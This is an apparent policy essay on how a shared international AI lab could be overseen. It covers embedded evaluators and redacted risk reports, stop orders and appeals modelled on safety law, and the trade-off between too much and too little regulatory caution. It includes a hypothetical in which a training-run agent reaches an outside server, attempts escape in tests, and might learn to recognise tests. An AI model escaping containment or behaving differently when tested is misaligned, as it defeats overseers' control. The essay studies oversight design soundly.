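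Anthropic's first announced partner for embedded evaluation was the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

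On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work inside the company. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. One of its criteria is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture may find it harder than METR to convince outsiders that it is independent, because much of its business is helping clients adopt AI.

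Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. A company that wanted to hide a problem could interpret the categories broadly.

Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor's agency can usually order the bank to change what it is doing. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious danger can only tell management and, subject to the redactions, the public.

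In November the arrangement was still voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for American legislation. Anthropic has also promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### What METR saw in the private reports

METR had already piloted risk assessments with five companies, usually with less access than embedded evaluators have. In March 2026, METR staff read an unredacted report on one Claude model for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and summarised for the public what Anthropic had redacted.

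In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the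 public evidence suggested.

Readers of the public version could not have known this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed, provided the company was not silently omitting the worst. The omissions made Anthropic's monitoring look better, though METR's review does not show that the company hid the worst. A safety authority that received only management's summary of monitoring failures could be misled in the same way, even if every sentence in it was true.

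METR's next assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

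The private evidence again revealed more than the public report. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

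METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic told the evaluators that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

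Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Anthropic reasonably replies that some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. In a shared lab, the authority could publish more of its evidence after a delay, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. But the delayed evidence would not help a member state decide whether to trust a current approval.

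### The authority as a route to the lab's secrets

In METR's case, the most informative evidence was also what Anthropic most wanted to keep from its competitors. The same training figures may be both safety information and trade secrets, so the founders of a shared lab could not solve the problem by giving examiners one and withholding the other.

Keeping secrets would be harder in a shared lab than in a company, because some competitors might be member states whose nationals work for the authority. The lab's engineers would come from the same countries, so management could not fairly treat the authority as the only possible source of leaks, though its examiners would see more of the lab than most engineers would.

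Spies and criminals would also have a reason to target the authority. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March 2026 and used up many of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses.

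Limiting what each examiner can see would reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Suppose each examiner with access to a model's weights has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. With 40 examiners, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%, but with six it is about 6%. But someone who sees only one part of the lab's work may not connect a warning sign there with one elsewhere, so a few senior examiners would still need to see everything.

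### When the host country bars foreigners

The host government could decide, without consulting the lab, what the authority is allowed to see. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. The order led to a public dispute with the company.

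A similar order could disable a multinational authority without mentioning it. Most of its examiners would lose access at once, while the host country's engineers carried on working. Treaty immunity might protect the lab, but probably not a contractor that ran its data centre. Even an order lasting only a few weeks could cover the whole period set for the authority to examine a new model.

### Four ways to protect both access and secrets

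The founders could first require security clearance for examiners. Clearance screens out some people with obvious divided loyalties, but it does little to stop a spy whose own government does the vetting, since that government trusts them. A joint panel from several member states could vet candidates instead, so that the host doesn't control who examines the lab. The panel would have to decide by a deadline and give written reasons for any refusal. The treaty would have to require the host to follow the panel's decisions when issuing visas and export licences, which would be a considerable concession.

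On-site viewing would let examiners study the weights and logs in a secure room without taking copies away. This would make the weights much harder to steal, because they are far too large to memorise, but it would do much less to protect a training method that an examiner could explain in a few sentences. Examiners would also need to be able to bring in their own testing software and run it on the authority's chips. Otherwise they would see only what management's tools displayed.

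A third remedy is to record every refusal. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that something was missing. A shared lab could log each request, who refused it and why, and send the log to every member state. This would take little work and would expose a manager who kept refusing the same kind of evidence. But the log would not give the authority the evidence it was refused, and a government willing to accept criticism could ignore it.

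The strongest remedy for denied access is a rule that withholds permission to proceed. If examiners could not see what they needed at a hold point, the work would wait until they could. By contrast, Iran's nuclear work continued when the country refused access to IAEA inspectors.

The rule also needs to cover models already in use inside the lab, which may not reach another hold point for months. The treaty could let the authority issue a stop order if management withheld such a model's logs for more than, say, three days.

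The rule also has two weaknesses. Examiners could ask for so much that no lab could comply, so each request should name the danger the evidence relates to. A host government could also deliberately delay the project by barring foreign examiners, which would trigger the rule. The authority could partly guard against this by keeping qualified substitutes of several nationalities, including the host's, and a second secure room in another member state. Neither would help if the host also blocked the data from leaving the country. The lab would then have to either stop or let one government's nationals judge the model alone, and stopping would be safer.

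## Who may overrule a stop, and when should it expire?

Once the authority has stopped a training run, management will want to restart it, and some member states will probably agree. Before that happens, the founders need to settle who may lift a stop, on what grounds, whether work stays halted during an appeal, and what happens if nobody reaches a decision. The last of these can determine the outcome if the governing board is divided.

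*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments of AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of when a stopped system may run again. Older safety law has dealt with this problem for decades.

### Stop orders in workplaces, mines and nuclear plants

British inspectors can serve two kinds of notice under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. An improvement notice gives an employer time to put a breach right. A prohibition notice bans, immediately if necessary, an activity that the inspector believes carries a risk of serious personal injury. Under section 24 of the Act, *Appeal against improvement or prohibition notice*, an appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal has decided, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal directs otherwise. Suspending even the milder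 notice has a drawback because, according to the regulator's guidance, HSE's *Notice of appeal*, the circumstances that led to it will persist in the meantime.

A dispute over a Chevron offshore installation shows how such an appeal works. In April 2013 an inspector decided that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed and had the metal tested. All of it was strong enough except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal could rely on these results, although nobody had them when the inspector acted. The court added that this was no criticism of the inspector, and that inspectors might act more readily if they knew an appeal could correct a mistake. Chevron would still have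 committed a crime if it had ignored the notice before the tribunal cancelled it.

An AI lab could adopt all of this. Its appeal body should consider all the evidence available by the hearing, and nobody should suffer for ordering a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. The founders should also avoid a gap that the case exposed. A British inspector cannot withdraw an immediate prohibition notice, even after seeing convincing proof that there was no risk, so the employer has to appeal.

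Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining* title, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger orders everyone out of the affected area, and the order lasts until an inspector decides that the danger and its causes are gone. The definition published by FMSHRC, the commission that hears mine safety appeals, covers any danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can fix it. The order must be written and signed, and must describe the danger in detail. Neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief from it.

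Such a stop can be very short. In one case (FMSHRC, 1991), a mine operator received orders over missing machine guards at 8:21 a.m. and had fixed the problem by 8:45. Miners' representatives can also appeal if they think an inspector has lifted an order too early. An AI lab should copy this right, because otherwise only people who want to restart would be able to appeal.

Orders from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, can also take effect at once. Under eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the company may ask the official presiding over the case to set aside the immediate effect because it rests on suspicion or error instead of adequate evidence. The NRC's staff must reply within five days. The company has to bring the challenge and produce evidence, but the staff must ultimately persuade the official that immediate effect is justified (Federal Register, 2015). The official cannot suspend the order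 in the meantime. A ruling that upholds the immediate effect is final. If the official rules against it, the order still stays in effect until the NRC's commissioners act.

All three systems normally keep work stopped during an appeal, and none of these immediate stops ends on a fixed date. That is reasonable for a corroded stair or a missing guard, because people can usually agree on when the danger has gone. They may never be as sure about a model that behaved deceptively in a few tests, and a stop with no end date could last for years because nobody wanted to take responsibility for lifting it.

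Aviation regulators have handled more complicated stops by specifying a repair. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. Perez recounts that the agency lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. The return did not depend on finishing the accident investigation. An AI lab could do the same if it understood the fault reasonably well, but a repair aimed only at the observed behaviour might miss its cause.

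### Expiry dates in recent AI proposals

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, proposes that emergency orders against AI agents expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are needed. Each order would state its reasons, the conditions for resuming and who can certify that the lab has met them. The companies affected would get prompt review. Similarly, the US Clean Air Act lets the regulator issue its own emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court is impracticable.

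The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown, offers a faster appeal but sets no expiry date for the order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, followed by review in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request would not suspend the order. Perez notes that the bill also sets no conditions for resuming.

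A stop can end quickly without a deadline if there is a definite fault to fix. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had pointed to a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block it. Access returned in stages and was fully restored 19 days after the order. But the government never disclosed a specific national security finding, so outsiders could not tell whether 19 days was too long or too short.

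Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a stop should need more senior support the longer it lasts. A staff member who halted a training run might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within the hour. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. A new pause would end without senior support, which limits the damage from someone who sabotages the project while claiming to be worried about safety. Once the board has the case, however, the pause continues unless a supermajority votes to restart. This seems right, because one engineer's doubt should not idle the lab for a month, but a pause over a danger that experts have confirmed should not lapse because a meeting ran out of time.

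Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. They leave the number of days to a later rulebook. They would require every override to be published with the reason and the name of the person responsible. Each lab would also publish in advance who can override whom and which body must be told. They also want someone to review the supervisor's decisions not to stop, because a regulator that never uses its powers is the more familiar failure in banking.

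If a stop has an expiry date, management could answer questions slowly until it runs out, since management holds most of the evidence. The treaty should pause the clock whenever management is late with evidence that the authority has requested. It should also require new evidence for any new stop after a lost appeal, so that the authority can't just issue the same order again. The US Interior Department did something similar in 2010, when it banned deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A court blocked the ban, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and the department withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt, because the first ruling covered only the first ban.

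### How the default decides a split vote

Suppose the governing board has the power to end or renew stops. It has nine member states with one vote each, and important decisions take two-thirds, or six votes. The founders could write the rule in several ways:

| Rule | States needed to end the stop | States needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses unless six states renew it | 4 | 6 |
| It stands unless six states lift it | 6 | 4 |
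| It stands unless all nine lift it | 9 | 1 |

The first two rules both require a two-thirds majority, but they can give different results. If all nine states vote, this happens only when the board splits five to four, because any larger majority has the six votes it needs. Close votes may be common on hard questions. If each state were equally likely to support or oppose the stop, and decided independently, the board would split five to four about 49% of the time. The stop would survive about 25% of votes under the first rule and 75% under the second. Real governments often vote with their allies, so these percentages are only an illustration. An absent state helps whichever side the default favours.

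Unequal votes would concentrate this power. MacAskill's plan would give the United States 52% of the votes, so it could end a stop alone under the first rule and keep one in place alone under the second.

The World Trade Organization uses the third rule for its rulings on trade disputes. Under the system it replaced in 1995, a ruling took effect only if no member objected, so the losing country could block it. Now a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, including the country that won. Members have never done so. However, an appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, can now stop a ruling from taking effect. The third rule would be too strong for an AI lab, because a single state with its own AI programme could keep the shared project idle for as long as it liked.

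The second rule is better than the first for a lab whose mistakes could harm people everywhere. The first, under which stops lapse without six governments' support, would also make the board the real safety authority. Regular renewal is still useful, but the authority's own members should do it. If they cannot decide, perhaps because seats are empty, the case should pass to an appeal panel while the work stays stopped. That way, inaction would not restart a dangerous model or leave a forgotten stop in place.

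Perez describes proposals for AI chips that would stop working unless someone periodically renewed their permission. This would protect the lab if an attacker disabled the authority. But whoever issued the renewals could stop the whole lab by doing nothing, and would not have to give a reason.

### One stop, from the first hour to the sixth month

In a hypothetical case, a lab has nine member states, a five-member authority and an appeal panel of three outside specialists. An emergency stop lasts three days unless the authority confirms it. A confirmed stop expires after 60 days unless the authority renews it, and six member states together can override it. One night, an agent in a training run that should be offline reaches an outside server.

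| Time | Who decides | On what evidence | With what record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The duty officer stops the run | A network log showing the connection | A signed order giving the reason, what may keep running and what would lift the stop |
| Day 3 | The authority confirms the stop, four votes to one | The full logs and management's first explanation | Written reasons and the dissent, which go to all nine states |
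| Day 24 | The appeal panel upholds the stop but allows a smaller run on isolated machines | New proof from management that a software update caused two of the three connections | A public ruling without technical secrets |
| Day 63 | The authority renews the stop | Its own tests, in which agents tried to get out in 6 of 200 trials | Updated reasons and conditions for restarting |
| Day 90 | The governing board votes five to four to override, one vote short | The authority's estimate of the risk and management's estimate of the cost | Each state's vote and reasons |
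| Day 123 | The authority renews the stop again | A safety case for a retrained model, which only management has tested | A list of the missing tests |
| Day 180 | The authority lifts the stop in two stages | Its own tests, with no attempt to get out in 2,000 trials | A certificate that management has met each condition, which staff or a member state may challenge within 30 days |

The standard of proof rises as the stop gets longer. One log entry is enough to halt a run for three days, because the lab can resume from a saved copy and loses little. By day 63 the authority has had time to test the model, so it should not be able to renew the stop based only on the original alarm.

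The vote on day 90 is the hardest moment. By then, the stop would have cost about $430 million if it had left 100,000 chips idle at $2 an hour, and a majority of governments want it to end. If stops lapse unless six states renew them, the run would restart that day with a model that had tried to escape in 3% of its tests.

The tests on day 180 found no escape attempts in 2,000 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, the 95% upper confidence limit. At that rate, a training run with a million trials could include up to 1,500 escape attempts. The model might also have learned to recognise the tests. The authority therefore lets the run restart with a few agents, and allows the full run only after reviewing their logs.

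### Should elected governments have the last word?

Governments have a strong claim to the final decision, because they answer to voters and how much risk to accept is a question of values. During a pandemic, for instance, the authority might describe a model's danger correctly, and six governments might still reasonably accept that danger because they need the model to help design a vaccine. In practice, governments can already make the final decision, since they can amend the treaty or leave it. If they have no lawful way to override a stop, they may attack the institution, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

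But a veto that is easy to override is only advice. When NASA's Administrator overruled his senior safety officials before the STS-121 shuttle flight, he needed nobody else's agreement. If an AI lab's director expected the board to overrule the authority, the lab would have less reason to fix a weak safety case and more reason to lobby ministers. The authority's members might also approve work they would otherwise stop, to avoid the embarrassment of being overruled. The governments deciding whether to override the authority would also have paid for the model.

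The founders could address much of both arguments by limiting the grounds for an override. Disputes about whether the danger is real would go to the appeal panel, whose specialists can judge the evidence. Governments could decide only whether to accept the risk the authority described. Six of the nine would have to sign a statement that quoted the authority's estimate and explained why they accepted the risk, and work would restart two weeks after the statement was published. The override would cover one model and one use. Governments could not override a stop while a model was outside its permitted network, because the danger would extend to many people whom none of them represents.

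The override should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, so that governments would have to defend it again with newer evidence. Canada has had a similar arrangement since 1982. Its legislatures can declare that a law applies despite certain constitutional rights, but each declaration lapses after five years unless they renew it. But Quebec's government, which objected to the new constitution, attached a declaration to every provincial law for the first three years. Publicity and expiry dates do little to restrain a government whose voters approve of what it is doing, and voters in all of an AI lab's member states might approve of pressing ahead.

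A rising vote threshold would help limit repeated overrides. The first override in any two years could require six votes and the next eight, so two states could keep the second stop in place. A rival state could then obstruct the lab more easily, since it would need only one ally, but the same six governments could not overrule the authority every time it refused.

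## Would a body with a veto say no too often?

The harder the authority's stops are to override, the more it matters that they are right. The authority can wrongly approve a model that proves harmful or wrongly refuse one that was safe, which statisticians call Type I and Type II errors. Carpenter and Ting point out in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* that the same errors occur in other fields, such as when a space agency launches a doomed rocket or grounds one that would have flown safely. Refusing everything would prevent all wrong approvals but would also hold back every safe model, so the authority has to accept some risk of both errors.

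### When is blocking worth it?

Suppose a harmful model would do L units of harm, a needless delay would do D units, and p is the probability that the model is harmful. Approving the model does pL units of harm on average, while blocking it does (1 − p)D, because the delay is needless only if the model is safe. Blocking is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(D + L). If L is 1,000 and D is 10, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%.

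Officials may use a different threshold, because they respond to blame as well as to losses. If people blame an official ten times more heavily per unit of harm than per unit of delay, the official will treat L as 10,000 and block once the risk reaches about 0.1%. If people blame delay ten times more heavily, the official will treat D as 100 and block only once the risk reaches about 9%.

The second official's worst mistakes are much larger. The average loss from approving a model with a risk just under 9% is about 82 higher than from blocking it, while the average loss from blocking one with a risk just over 0.1% is only about 9 higher than from approving it. But if most models carry small risks, the cautious official will make mistakes far more often, and the total loss could be just as large.

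### Has the American drug regulator been too strict?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, and researchers have argued for fifty years about whether it refuses too often. Its wrong approvals are much easier to see than its wrong refusals. The arthritis drug Vioxx was on sale for about five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004. Carpenter and Ting cite a controversial FDA memorandum suggesting that Vioxx caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. They also cite an estimate that the late arrival of a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, cost more than 10,000 American lives a year, but they know of no study confirming it.

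Patients who die waiting for a drug often never learn that it might have helped, so few people complain on their behalf. *Drug Kingpin*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology by a critic of the FDA, argues that this makes officials too cautious. A harmful drug brings attacks from the press and investigations by Congress, while a delayed one rarely does.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of caution in drug regulation. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress had required companies to prove that their drugs worked, not only that they were safe. Companies introduced about 42 drugs a year based on new chemicals between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs without reducing the proportion that were ineffective, according to Reason's *Spotlight*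 (1976), a sympathetic profile. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

Comparing the years before and after a law cannot rule out other causes. Drug research was becoming less productive in Britain too, though less sharply, so the American law probably explains only part of the American decline. Peltzman also had to estimate the value of drugs that nobody had developed. A 1977 essay published by the Cato Institute says the policy community gave such studies an exceedingly chilly reception. It adds that nobody can know a drug's risks and benefits precisely, and that weighing them depends on values people may not share.

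A regulator can be slow without being timid. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models an agency that guards its reputation for protecting the public and so treats approval as practically irreversible. The agency learns more about a drug while it waits, though less with each extra month, so it holds back some drugs that already look worth approving in case new information changes its judgment. The D/(D + L) rule leaves out this value of waiting. Well-organised patients, such as people with AIDS, push the agency to approve sooner by making delay politically damaging, so the speed of approval depends partly on which patients can complain.

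### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by a deadline. That deadline has been six months for urgent drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with those it approved at other times.

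KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures that Carpenter published after the FDA found mistakes in the data. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the most serious type of safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

A follow-up study of 337 drugs, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), found a similar pattern. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new serious warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Among urgent drugs still under review, the rate of approval was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. The FDA also consulted its outside advisers less often after the deadlines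 took effect.

The FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. Difficult cases may both take longer to review and be more dangerous, although the researchers compared similar drugs to reduce this problem. They accept that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm by getting drugs to patients sooner.

### One standard can be too strict and too lax

Designers of drug trials usually accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit on that chance would do the least total damage for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used national figures on the burden of disease to weigh the side effects of a useless drug against the loss of an effective one. The best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times looser than the standard,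 and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the standard. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

These limits apply to the chance that a useless drug passes its trial, so they can't be compared with the 1% threshold for harm. They also depend on how much weight the researchers gave to side effects, and a dying patient might weigh side effects differently from a healthy voter. But the method makes those weights explicit, so people can argue about them.

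Montazerhodjat and Lo also argue that a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than one for 10,000. An AI safety authority could likewise require more testing for a model meant for a billion users than for one meant for fifty researchers. It might accept more risk from a model needed for urgent medical research than from one that writes advertisements.

### Adding more vetoes

Founders who fear wrong approvals may want to give several bodies a veto. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) set out a theory of organisational reliability that included both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. In such a model, each extra office that must agree to a launch makes a disaster less likely but makes NASA more likely to ground a sound shuttle. If any one office can approve a launch alone, adding offices has the opposite effect.

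Suppose an AI lab proposes 1,000 steps, of which 10 are dangerous. Each reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous steps and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. As before, a harmful approval counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless delay as 10.

| Reviewers who must all agree | Dangerous steps approved | Safe steps blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 50 | 1,495 |
| Two | 0.1 | 97 | 1,065 |
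| Three | 0.01 | 141 | 1,422 |

The second reviewer is well worth having, but the third causes more delay than the extra safety justifies. If a harmful approval were counted as a loss of 10,000, three reviewers would be best. The example assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

A shared lab could easily end up with three vetoes, held by its safety authority, its governing board and the host country's regulator. Each veto would give a rival state another way to obstruct the lab.

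### A power that nobody uses

A regulator can also hold a strong power for years and never use it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse, one of the country's two biggest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that FINMA used many of these powers and expressed concerns for years, but never took the strongest step available. Between 2018 and 2022, by its own count, FINMA carried out 108 inspections at the bank and listed 382 problems to fix. In March 2023, Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend and UBS took it over. FINMA then said its powers needed strengthening.

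FINMA had a reason to hesitate, because withdrawing a big bank's licence could have started the panic that the regulator wanted to prevent. This is only one case, and people remember it because it ended badly, while a supervisor who quietly saves a bank leaves much less evidence.

An AI authority that could only shut down the whole lab would probably hesitate in the same way, so it also needs smaller powers, such as cutting off one model's internet access or limiting its users. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every time they use the strongest. Warnings work only if the people receiving them believe an order may follow.

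### Which way would an AI authority lean?

Delays at a shared lab would be obvious to the governments paying for its idle chips, whereas the FDA's delays are mostly invisible. If those governments controlled the careers of the authority's members, the authority would probably approve too much.

Fixed terms and guaranteed funding would remove much of that pressure. But members would still expect the public to blame them after a disaster, and few people would blame them for a medical discovery that came a year late. The protections that make the authority independent would therefore tend to make it more cautious. Some extra caution is reasonable when mistakes could harm people everywhere, but the founders should expect it and decide how much they want.

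### Why AI strains the calculation

The threshold is useful only if people can roughly agree on p. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, has put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, while other researchers consider it negligible. Estimates for a single model could differ just as widely. If one credible expert says 0.05% and another says 5%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold, and whoever chooses the expert in effect makes the decision.

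The worst loss may also be irreversible and too large to put a sensible number on. If L is a million instead of a thousand, the threshold falls to 0.001%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less often than that would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and even those would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently in real use. Treating the loss as unlimited would forbid every model with any risk, including one that might prevent another disaster.

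For irreversible harms, the authority would do better to ask whether the lab's containment would hold even if the estimate of the AI model's behaviour were wrong. Carpenter's model suggests also asking whether the authority would learn anything by waiting. A month's delay is easier to justify if the lab uses it to run a promising new test than if the authority is only waiting for its doubts to fade.

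The formula can also include the risk that delay lets a less careful rival outside the lab take the lead. Let q be the amount by which the delay raises the chance that such a rival causes the same loss L. Blocking is then right only when p exceeds (D + qL)/(D + L). If q is 2%, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 3%.

Management could use this argument against every stop, because q is even harder to estimate than p. The argument is strongest against a long stop in a close race. For a two-week stop at a lab that is a year ahead, q would be close to zero. Management should have to say who the rival is, how far behind it is and how much of the lead the stop would use up.

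### Remedies for too much caution and too little

A deadline, like those President Trump ordered for the American nuclear regulator, prevents an authority from refusing by never answering. The drug studies suggest that a deadline can also leave less time for the final stage of a review, when officials consult outsiders and write the warnings. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter said that investors, analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as the date approaches. He recommended paying for more reviewers and relying less on deadlines.

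If the safety authority in an AI lab misses a deadline, it should have to publish its reasons and the questions still open, and the work should stay on hold. If a missed deadline counted as approval, management could gain by overloading the authority with paperwork. More examiners would help most, because they would shorten delays without lowering the standard of proof.

Conditional approval reduces the possible harm instead. Suppose limiting a model to a small group of users cuts L from 1,000 to 100. The threshold then rises to about 9%, so a model with a 5% risk could go ahead in limited form. This works for misuse, where harm tends to grow with the number of users, but it does little about a model that might escape, since one copy could be enough to cause the harm.

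Temporary permissions also tend to become permanent. The FDA approves some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises further trials. Some companies finished those trials years late, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA require such trials to begin before approval. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who came to regret the campaign for faster access, because it had released toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked. An AI lab's conditional approvals should therefore expire unless management supplies the promised evidence on time.

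Publishing the losses from each delay would make it harder for the authority to ignore the people harmed by waiting. Idle chips are easy to price, but estimating the losses from slower medical research would take the same kind of guesswork that Peltzman used. Management would be tempted to exaggerate, so outside economists should check its figures against what happened after earlier delays. The authority should publish its own estimate of the possible harm from going ahead alongside those figures. Otherwise readers would have only a vague description of the safety risk to weigh against a precise figure for idle chips.

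Appeals do little to correct excessive leniency, because management has no reason to appeal an approval. Outside reviewers could examine a random sample of both refusals and approvals every year. They should read each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without being told what happened next. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want reviews to judge the decision instead of its outcome. They compare an official who fears any bad result to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

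Wrong refusals would still be hard to find, because nobody sees what a blocked model would have done. The authority could keep testing a few blocked models in isolation and compare the results with its earlier forecasts, but it could not test projects that nobody had proposed. Carpenter and Ting point out that companies decide what to submit partly by guessing what the regulator will do, so they can be very cautious even when the regulator refuses few submissions. The reviewers should therefore ask the lab's research teams which projects they dropped because they expected a refusal.
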